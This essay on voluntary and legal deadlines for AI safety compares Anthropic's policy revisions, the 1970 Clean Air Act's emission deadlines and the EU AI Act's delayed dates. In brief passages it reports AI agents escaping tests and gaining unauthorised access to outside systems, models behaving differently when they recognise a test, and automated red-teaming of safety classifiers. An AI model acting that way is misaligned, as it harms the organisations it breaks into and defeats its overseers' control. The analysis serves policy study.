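Anthropic postponed its plan for a highly secure research environment by four and a half months, ten days before the plan was due. It wanted the staff to work on its wider list of security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were practical within the next year or two. Both reasons are sensible. But Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them, and an outsider cannot easily tell a change of priorities from a failure to deliver. In October, Anthropic declared the goal broadly achieved but said it had not focused on the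 physical security included in the original description.

The constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic had promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it reworded the promise so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the changed version, and called the edit a clarification. If Anthropic revised the text internally on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 July, the old wording would have required publication by 30 May and the new wording by 29 September.

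Anthropic retired the constitution goal 18 days after its target date. It had kept the public constitution up to date and assessed its models' behaviour against it, but had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That may be a good reason to stop, although nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

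The most precise result comes from testing an automated system against bounty hunters. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its classifiers, and it built the system to do the same. The system and the outsiders attempted the same eight questions against three generations of the classifier, for 24 comparisons in all. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

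Even here, Anthropic had some freedom in deciding whether it had succeeded. The goal was to match the collective ability of all the bounty hunters, who might together find many different weaknesses, but Anthropic describes a comparison with the best single submission on each question. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the contest used only the biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic judged its system's findings to be more substantial overall and plans to publish more details.

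The policy provides some checks on these judgements. Anthropic must describe missed goals and changes to the roadmap in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap and anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so it could show that Anthropic had reported on a goal without showing that the work was any good.

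### Whether commitments should be easy to revise

Holden Karnofsky helped design the first Responsible Scaling Policy and later led the work on version 3.0. Shortly before he joined Anthropic full-time, he argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that companies should make safety commitments early and revise them often.

Karnofsky contrasts AI with nuclear power, where regulators can estimate the chance of a specific accident, such as damage to the reactor core. The possible harms from AI are broader and less well understood, and the systems that would cause the worst of them do not exist yet. Solid risk management could take decades to develop. AI companies release products before their analysis is complete, and Karnofsky wants them to develop safety practices the same way, by trying a rough version, finding its faults and improving it. He asks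 critics to focus less on a framework's rigor and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions.

By that standard, Anthropic has done well. It revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months, and some of the revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. But a count of revisions doesn't distinguish those that strengthen the policy from those that weaken it. Several of Anthropic's largest changes, including the removal of the pause, reduced what it had to do.

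The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, sees a different pattern. Gallagher, writing about its findings, argues that companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The evidence includes releases by OpenAI and Google, as well as xAI's coding model.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating also required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no reliable way to measure that ability. Two outside critics found the wording clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

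The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance. It first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

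These cases come from a watchdog that looks for violations, so they can't show how often companies keep their promises. Anthropic, for example, kept its commitment on ASL-3 safeguards. In the disputes at OpenAI, Google and xAI, each company decided whether its own rule applied to its product. A firm date would have made little difference, because the disputes were about what each company had to do rather than when it had to do it.

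Karnofsky also worries about companies judging themselves. Gallagher reports him saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a commercially devastating slowdown. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. But if a company has to penalise itself whenever it reports bad results, a harsher penalty gives it a stronger reason not to find any.

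Karnofsky and his colleagues responded by removing most of the punishment. Gallagher would keep the standards demanding but take the judgement away from the companies, as in financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Softer goals probably make honest reporting easier, and Anthropic's admission that it tested less than it intended is a small example. But they also remove much of the reason to finish expensive work on time. An independent judge could preserve both honest reporting and the incentive to meet deadlines, if the judge had enough access and the standard was worth meeting.

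### What a missed date has cost

So far, missing a voluntary date appears to have had few consequences for companies. xAI was six months late with its framework and kept releasing models. Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late and gave itself twice as long for the next ones. When it postponed a roadmap goal, it had to publish a paragraph explaining why. Neither company appears to have paid a fine or lost a contract as a result.

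Companies have also abandoned whole promises with almost as little consequence. Wildeford describes how Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He thinks companies care about their reputations, but only while governments and the public are paying attention.

Wildeford also points to possible legal liability. A court deciding whether a company was negligent often considers what similar companies do, so a voluntary practice that becomes common can become evidence of reasonable care. This would matter only if a company's model had caused harm and the victims could prove it, so a company that was merely late would owe nothing. Some US states have since made it an offence for developers to break their own published frameworks, which gives developers more reason to keep their promises but also a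 reason to promise less.

A developer that gets no reward for meeting a deadline and almost no penalty for missing it has only its own reasons to be on time. The voluntary deadlines that companies have met were mostly for work that took fairly little effort, such as publishing documents, building prototypes and starting projects. Anthropic's goal for July 2027 is a more demanding test because it involves strengthening security across the whole company while staff are also trying to release new models.

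## How the 1970 Clean Air Act set deadlines before the technology existed

A legal deadline is harder for a company to ignore than a voluntary one, but the government can still postpone it. On 31 December 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants from car exhaust by the 1975 and 1976 model years. No manufacturer yet knew how to do this in a car it could mass-produce. Legal deadlines for standards that existing technology cannot yet meet are called technology-forcing. Carmakers met one of the three limits five years late and another six years late, and Congress relaxed the third.

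Before the 1970 Act, laws passed in 1965 and 1967 let officials set emission limits only as strict as existing technology allowed, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling on the Act's deadline by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. A carmaker that invented a better control therefore risked a stricter limit. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled the case.

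### The limits, the test and the penalty

From the 1975 model year, a new car could emit at most 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, a tenth of what the government had allowed in 1970. Both limits were about 95 percent below the emissions of a car with no controls. From 1976, a new car could emit at most 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided whether each model complied. Technicians ran prototypes through a fixed driving schedule on rollers in a laboratory and measured the exhaust. Some prototypes had to cover 50,000 miles, which the Act treated as a car's useful life, and still pass. A press release from EPA (1973) announced limits on the maintenance a manufacturer could do on these cars during the test, because constant tuning would have made the results meaningless.

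A manufacturer that sold cars without a certificate faced a penalty of up to $10,000 per car, which was more than most new cars cost. If it sold a million, it could owe $10 billion.

Manufacturers could ask EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year, and EPA had 60 days to answer. Its administrator could agree only if the delay was essential to the public interest, the company had made "all good faith efforts", and the company had shown that effective technology was not available in time. Congress had also ordered a study by the National Academy of Sciences as an independent check, and the administrator could not grant the suspension if that study found that the technology was available in time.

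### The first refusal

The industry said the deadline was impossible to meet. According to Time's *Two Key Decisions*, Henry Ford II said that his company could not meet the standards and that the timetable would force it to suspend most of its US car operations. Five manufacturers applied for the extra year in spring 1972. On 12 May, EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, rejected all five applications.

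His evidence was thin. Carmakers and their suppliers had submitted data on 500 test cars, of which only one met the 1975 limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles. The most promising cars used a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system in which metals such as platinum help to burn off the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. EPA predicted how well these cars would perform at the end of their lives with the formula

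emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

Suppose a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. To predict emissions as the car aged, EPA would have multiplied that figure by 0.80, its average factor for Ford's cars, and expected the car to get cleaner and emit 0.24 grams. The National Academy of Sciences used a factor of 2.5, which gives 0.75 grams, nearly twice the limit. General Motors had tested few converters of the right kind, so EPA took emissions from General Motors cars without converters and assumed that a device tested mostly on Fords would work equally well on them.

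### What the court decided

The manufacturers appealed, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to EPA. The judges held that EPA could use predictions but had to show they were reliable, especially when the only real test results contradicted them. EPA had never explained, for example, why Ford's converters would not deteriorate.

The court also compared the harm that each possible mistake would do. An unnecessary suspension would do little, because the 1974 limits already required cuts of 80 percent in hydrocarbons and 69 percent in carbon monoxide. If EPA wrongly refused a suspension, carmakers might be unable to sell their 1975 models. About one American job in seven depended on car production, and the judges wrote that EPA's power to shut the industry down "would undoubtedly never be exercised".

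One EPA official had argued that the agency should refuse to suspend the standard because it could relax the standard later, but could hardly withdraw a suspension once companies had relied on it. The judges replied that a late relaxation would punish whichever company had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and emission controls then made cars accelerate and start less well. If EPA relaxed the standard at the last minute, Ford would have spent its money on cars that customers liked less than its rivals' dirtier ones.

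Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges should not assess deterioration factors. He wanted EPA to let the companies challenge its methods and cross-examine witnesses before it decided, so that people who understood the engineering could expose mistakes.

### Converters for California first

Ruckelshaus held two more weeks of hearings and granted the one-year suspension on 11 April 1973. He gave his reasons in a document printed in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), the Senate Committee on Public Works' record of its hearings on the suspension. The technology had improved quickly in eleven months. Of six General Motors cars that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the 1975 limits and two came close. EPA's staff were now confident that models making up at least 66 percent of the industry's sales could pass, though the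 share was 93 percent at General Motors, 55 percent at Ford and zero at Chrysler.

Ruckelshaus was more worried about manufacturing. The industry would have to make and fit more than ten million converters in a year, having never mass-produced one, and a faulty part could stop the assembly lines. He would have discounted this warning if it had come only from carmakers, but two makers of converter parts agreed, even though a delay would reduce their own sales.

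He therefore set stricter interim limits for California than for other states. Manufacturers would need a converter on practically every car they sold in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, but could sell most models elsewhere without one.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
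| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit in the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The economist Lawrence White wrote in *The auto pollution muddle* (1973) that all parties promptly condemned the compromise. *Time* reported that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called it "capitulation", while carmakers were angry about the interim limits.

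Manufacturers put converters on most of their 1975 cars nationwide, not just in California. According to a 1975 passage in the Congressional Record, they had achieved 83 percent of the final goal. That figure matches the reduction that the interim limits required relative to an uncontrolled car. Under those limits, the cars could still emit more than three and a half times the hydrocarbons that Congress had meant to allow that year.

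### Honda's engine

Honda met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. Its CVCC engine ignited a small amount of fuel-rich mixture in a side chamber, and the flame burned a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder, which produced less pollution. Ruckelshaus reported that every Honda the EPA had tested met the limits "with ease". Honda had also adapted a Chevrolet Vega, which met the limits and used less fuel than before. Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, met the limits with a rotary engine, though it used at least 15 percent more fuel than a conventional engine.

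After Honda's success, American manufacturers could no longer argue that nobody could build a car that clean. They could still argue that they couldn't build ten million of them by 1975. That was the question that mattered legally, because the court had told EPA to consider whether the industry could meet basic demand for cars. Ruckelshaus concluded that converting the other companies' factories to Honda's system would take well over five years. A small rival's success is therefore good evidence that a standard is achievable, but weaker evidence that a whole industry can meet it by a given date.

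Ruckelshaus thought strict limits were the best way to spread a better engine, because buyers would then see its advantages and competitors would have to copy it. By that reasoning, the suspension took away part of Honda's reward for being early.

### How the dates moved

EPA also suspended the nitrogen oxide limit for one year in July 1973. In 1974, after an oil embargo made fuel economy a national concern, Congress postponed all three limits by another year. EPA delayed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits again in March 1975 because it feared converters were emitting sulphuric acid. Three months later, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975), President Gerald Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits until 1981. Congress set new dates in August 1977, when manufacturers were about to start building 1978 models that did not comply with the law.

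| Limit in the 1970 Act (grams per mile) | Original model year | Postponed to | What finally happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons, 0.41 | 1975 | 1976, 1977, 1978 | In force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide, 3.4 | 1975 | 1976, 1977, 1978 | In force from 1981, with waivers for some models until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 0.4 | 1976 | 1977, 1978 | Relaxed to 1.0 from 1981; 0.4 phased in from 1994 |

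Carmakers met the 1981 limits largely with the three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides. Companies outside the car industry, mainly catalyst manufacturers, had developed its core technology.

### Why a $10,000 penalty was hard to believe

The National Academy of Sciences estimated that the emission controls on a 1975 car with a converter would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 car. In theory, even a 2 percent chance of a $10,000 penalty would have justified that expense, because its expected cost was $200. But if a company was sure that the government would never close it down, it would expect to pay nothing, so a $500 penalty that officials were certain to collect would have been a stronger threat.

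A company that expects the government to give way can save money by hiring lawyers and lobbyists instead of developing a cleaner engine. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a commentary in a law journal, repeats an observation that lawyers and lobbyists cost much less than pollution control. In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), Puller examines a regulator that cannot commit to a standard. Firms then have a reason to hold back inventions, because the regulator will set a softer standard if the technology looks poor. Puller also examines the opposite incentive in industries with only a few firms, where an innovator may gain if its success leads the regulator to impose a standard that is expensive for its rivals. Honda was in roughly that position.

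*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) studied how the three largest American manufacturers responded to the deadline. According to the summary in *Regulator credibility* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008), General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, while Chrysler may have held back because it did not believe that regulators would enforce the Act. Ruckelshaus's figures fit this account. In each of the three years after Congress passed the law, Chrysler spent between a tenth and a sixth as much on emission control as either of its larger rivals, and about a third as much per dollar of sales.

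Chrysler's size may also have mattered. The even smaller American Motors spent about as much as Chrysler relative to market share, and Chrysler spent about the same percentage of its research budget on emissions as the other two did. Chrysler's cars got the same interim limits as everyone else's, so it gained an extra year despite having done less to prepare.

EPA also found it difficult to tell whether a company was unable to comply or unwilling. The settlement of the 1969 conspiracy case prohibited carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how this left EPA short of information, which it tried to get through its hearings. It could demand documents and question suppliers, who had a reason to contradict their customers because they stood to profit from a strict standard. But contradicting a customer could be risky. A representative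 of Engelhard, which made catalysts, testified that Chrysler had refused to buy from it partly because of its aggressive testimony a year earlier. EPA then obtained six volumes of Chrysler's documents, which showed that a member of the company's emissions committee had twice protested that it was spreading its efforts too widely.

### Whether forcing the technology worked

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) argues that how regulators implement such a mandate strongly affects whether new technology appears and spreads. It compares the emission limits with a federal airbag mandate from 1969. Most new cars had converters within five years of the 1970 Act, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Hounshell, 2007), a study of patents, also found that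 the emission standards led American carmakers to innovate. Patents are a measure of invention, not of cleaner air, but together with the jump in test results between 1972 and 1973 they make it likely that the law sped up work on emission controls.

*Automobile Emissions Control Policy* is more critical, calling the progress slow, costly and inequitable and blaming perverse incentives and the industry's delaying tactics. It also notes that cars on the road exceeded the federal limits because drivers tampered with the controls, neglected maintenance or used leaded petrol, which ruins a converter. EPA missed these problems because it tested carefully maintained prototypes. Manufacturers could also exploit the test. Ruckelshaus noted that Ford traditionally set the air-fuel mixture differently in its test cars than in the cars it sold.

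The critics would have charged a fee on emissions instead. A carmaker whose emissions were slightly over the target would owe a modest sum, which the government could collect without closing a factory. The threat of a penalty would have been more believable, and companies would have had a reason to keep cutting emissions after they reached the target. But a fee would not have guaranteed any particular level of air quality, and Congress would have faced the same lobbying over how high to set the fee.

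Despite their disputes, the carmakers and EPA agreed on what to reduce. Laboratories could measure hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in grams and repeat each other's tests, and by 1972 engineers knew that converters were the most promising approach. A deadline for making AI models safe may have none of these advantages. Many safety scores partly measure general ability, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and researchers do not know which method, if any, would reliably prevent deception. A regulator would then struggle to distinguish a developer that could not comply from one that had not tried, and would face pressure to extend the deadline for everyone, as the EU has already done with some dates in its AI Act. The 1970 approach would better suit a narrower task, such as making a classifier resist a known type of attack, provided the regulator also tested the version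 customers use.

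## How the EU AI Act's deadlines were set and moved

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages over several years. The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, apply directly to frontier developers. Other duties cover "high-risk" systems, which are used where mistakes can seriously harm people, as in hiring, credit assessment, policing and medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months but did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

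The table compares the Act's original dates with those in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. Each maximum penalty is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, usually whichever is higher.

| Duty | Original date | Current date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Same | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose duties, new models | 2 August 2025 | Same | €15 million or 3%, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
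| General-purpose duties, models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Same | €15 million or 3% |
| Mark AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Same | €15 million or 3% |
| Mark AI-generated content, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
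| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Keep AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children, off the market | None | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |

### Why the high-risk dates moved

The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve suitable accuracy, but it leaves the technical details to standards written by two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. FoxxeLabs' *EU Council Approves 16-Month Extension for AI Act High-Risk System Rules* reports that the committee drafting the standards indicated the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after companies were supposed to comply. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further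 Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*. National governments were also slow to set up regulators and a system for certifying products.

Companies had been asking for more time since at least July 2025, when dozens of large European firms, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for Europe to compete. The Commission refused. On 4 July a spokesperson said, "We have legal deadlines established in a legal text", and named August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems (Prighter, 2025). In November the Commission proposed postponing that date.

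The Omnibus gives delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities as its main reasons for moving the date, and adds that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. These reasons are hard to separate from the lobbying, because the missing standards were the companies' best argument. The companies had also asked for a pause in the general-purpose duties and didn't get one, which suggests that lobbying alone was not enough to win a delay. However, they asked only a month before those duties were due to start, so there was little time to change the law.

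The Commission first proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. Duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final law dropped this condition and set 2 December 2027 as the start date for those systems. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but they may also have gained time they didn't need. If the standards had been ready in December 2026, the duties could have started in June 2027 under the original proposal.

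White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July 2026, only six days before the original deadline. Until then, companies had to decide how much to spend on meeting a deadline that might disappear, as American carmakers did in 1977 while waiting for Congress.

### What the delay cost companies that were ready

The best argument for postponement is that a company can't comply with a standard nobody has written. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to guess how a regulator will measure accuracy and which groups of applicants it will compare. If the maker guesses wrong, it pays for the work twice. This is a good reason to delay the requirements that depend on a standard. But a company doesn't need a standard to keep records or name someone to supervise a system, so the EU could have kept the original date for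 those tasks.

Postponement also penalises companies that prepared on time. They paid for testing and paperwork that their competitors could put off for another 16 months. The D.C. Circuit had the same worry about Ford in 1973. Some of that spending will still be useful, because the work will count in December 2027 and some customers may want it sooner. But companies that ignored the first deadline have learned that doing so saved them money.

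That lesson affects the next deadline. Suppose that preparing on time costs a company €1 million, rushing to catch up after the duties begin costs €1.5 million, and another postponement would cut the cost to €0.5 million. If the company believes the date will hold with probability *h*, waiting costs it on average, in millions of euros,

1.5*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*) = 0.5 + *h*.

A company should therefore prepare on time only if it thinks the date is at least 50 percent likely to hold. A company that was 80 percent sure the first date would hold, but is 40 percent sure the second will, will now wait.

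The Omnibus tries to prevent a second postponement by telling the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time". But it gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the Act with existing product-safety rules, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring products after sale. The second date is only three months before the deadline for makers of stand-alone systems. If the Commission is late again, these makers will have the same argument for another extension.

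The delay also exempts more products. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. If a company sells even one unit before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. A company could launch its applicant-ranking program in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers for years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed date by which they must comply even if unchanged, 2 August 2030. Software changes often, so many exemptions may be short, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline and describe later updates as minor.

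### Why the general-purpose duties kept their date

Developers of general-purpose models had a compliance guide when their duties began. The Act called for this guide, a voluntary Code of Practice, and independent experts finished it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the duties took effect. The duties were also closer to what frontier developers had already promised in Seoul. All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

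The general-purpose duties also applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate developers, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Until then, it expected developers to work informally with its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. A date is easier to keep when nobody faces a fine for missing it, so these duties are only partly a counterexample to the high-risk delay. Still, the year without fines gave developers time to learn what the AI Office wanted, without rewarding those who had done nothing with a later start.

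Developers get two extra years, until 2 August 2027, to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. Most older high-risk systems have no such final deadline. Frontier developers replace their models so quickly that many will have withdrawn these older models before the 2027 deadline.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models that may pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter's main deadlines are tied to stages in a model's development and release rather than to calendar dates.

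| What a signatory must do | When |
|---|---|
| Adopt a safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards | By release, or up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim report |
| Make a first report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

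A developer may have to notify the Commission while still training a model, so the framework can be due long before the model is released. The full risk report is not due until release.

Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what those evaluators should get, including the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access would let them see what a model can do with its filters off, but evaluators have often had much less.

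The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if it has tried and failed to find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is as safe as one that has already passed. The first exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it could benefit a developer that doesn't look very hard. The second relies partly on comparing the models' scores in standard tests, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Since many safety tests mostly measure general ability, a similar score is weak evidence that a new model is equally safe.

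### Signing as a reward for early compliance

The European Commission wanted developers to sign the Code before the duties began in August 2025. In return, it promised signatories less paperwork and greater legal certainty than it offered companies that proved their compliance in other ways. The Commission also accepts in its *General FAQ* that signatories may need time to carry out all of the Code's measures, such as those on security. *Article 101* requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify a discount.

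These benefits do not give signatories a safe harbour. The Omnibus states that following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. The AI Office can still question a signatory, test its models and fine it.

Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that 26 companies had signed the code by August 2025. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

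The inducement costs the EU far less than the kind of milestone payment ZEW proposed, and it brought in most of the leading American developers within weeks. But it rewards a promise rather than a verified result. Most of the developers that signed had already published safety frameworks, so some were probably agreeing to work they would have done anyway. The promised certainty also mattered little during the first year, when the Commission couldn't fine anyone.

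There is some evidence that cooperation has since brought lighter scrutiny. In August 2026 the AI Office sent questions about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as companies that had neither published the required summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office. A company could have avoided those questions by publishing on time or perhaps by joining the talks. Signing the Code offered less protection from questions about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, which received the most pointed ones, had both signed the whole Code.

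### The largest possible fine

Meta is a useful example because it rejected the Code but still has to obey the Act. Its revenue for 2025 topped $200 billion, according to Business Standard's *Meta faces EU warning over scam ads on Facebook, Instagram*. Taking $200 billion as its turnover, the maximum fine for breaking the general-purpose rules would be

0.03 × $200 billion = $6 billion.

Three percent of Meta's annual turnover, about 11 days of revenue, is far more than €15 million, so the percentage applies. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3 percent of €500 million is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 percent of that.

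A developer weighs the fine against what it gains by complying late. If Meta thought there was a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost would be $600 million, or about one day's revenue. That might not be enough to make it delay a major product. But a company can survive a 3 percent fine, so the threat is easier to believe than the 1970 penalty of $10,000 per car.

The Commission can also keep a model off the EU market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to do so as an urgent measure before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. For a company that depends on its newest models, losing several months of European sales of one could hurt more than a fine.

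The same regulation sets out how the Commission can check a model itself. It can demand the same access as the developer's employees, including access to the model's weights, and make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer or its competitors in the past 12 months. Such a check is much closer to independent verification than an evaluation the developer arranges. However, considering past contracts may rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, because developers are their main customers.

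### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday. Besides asking about copyright, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release.

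Some of the questions concerned incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the two companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient.

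On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told ECO and other journalists that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A five-day reporting deadline is of little use in such a case, because it starts only when the developer finds out about the incident.

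Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that many of the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, whereas these agents escaped during the companies' own tests. If the Act does not cover such incidents, a developer could meet every deadline in it and still be running a dangerous system internally.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under the general-purpose rules or opened formal proceedings against one. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will not impose fines. It must send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before fining it, and it generally has five years from the breach to act.

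The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines under the AI Act may be slow and rare. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reports that the Commission has policed large platforms under that law since April 2023 and made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases. It has fined three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). The Commission says its decisions have to hold up in court and that it would rather improve platforms than punish them. It recently closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report. The AI Act also lets the Commission accept binding promises from developers, so a developer that misses a deadline might be able to negotiate a new one instead of paying a fine.

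## Audit dates and registered verifiers in Illinois, New York and California

The EU checks frontier developers through a public regulator, whereas Illinois will require them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. New York and California have no such requirement, but California has passed rules for the auditors, after legislators dropped a plan to protect approved developers from lawsuits.

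### What the three states require of developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois' SB 315 follow in January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) finds the scope and substance of the three laws very similar, apart from the Illinois audits. Their main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

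The laws deal with catastrophic risk. In California this means outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Each developer must publish a safety framework for that risk and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new model no later than the model's release, and send state officials its assessments of catastrophic risk.

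SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors and place no duties on developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | A state agency and AI auditors |
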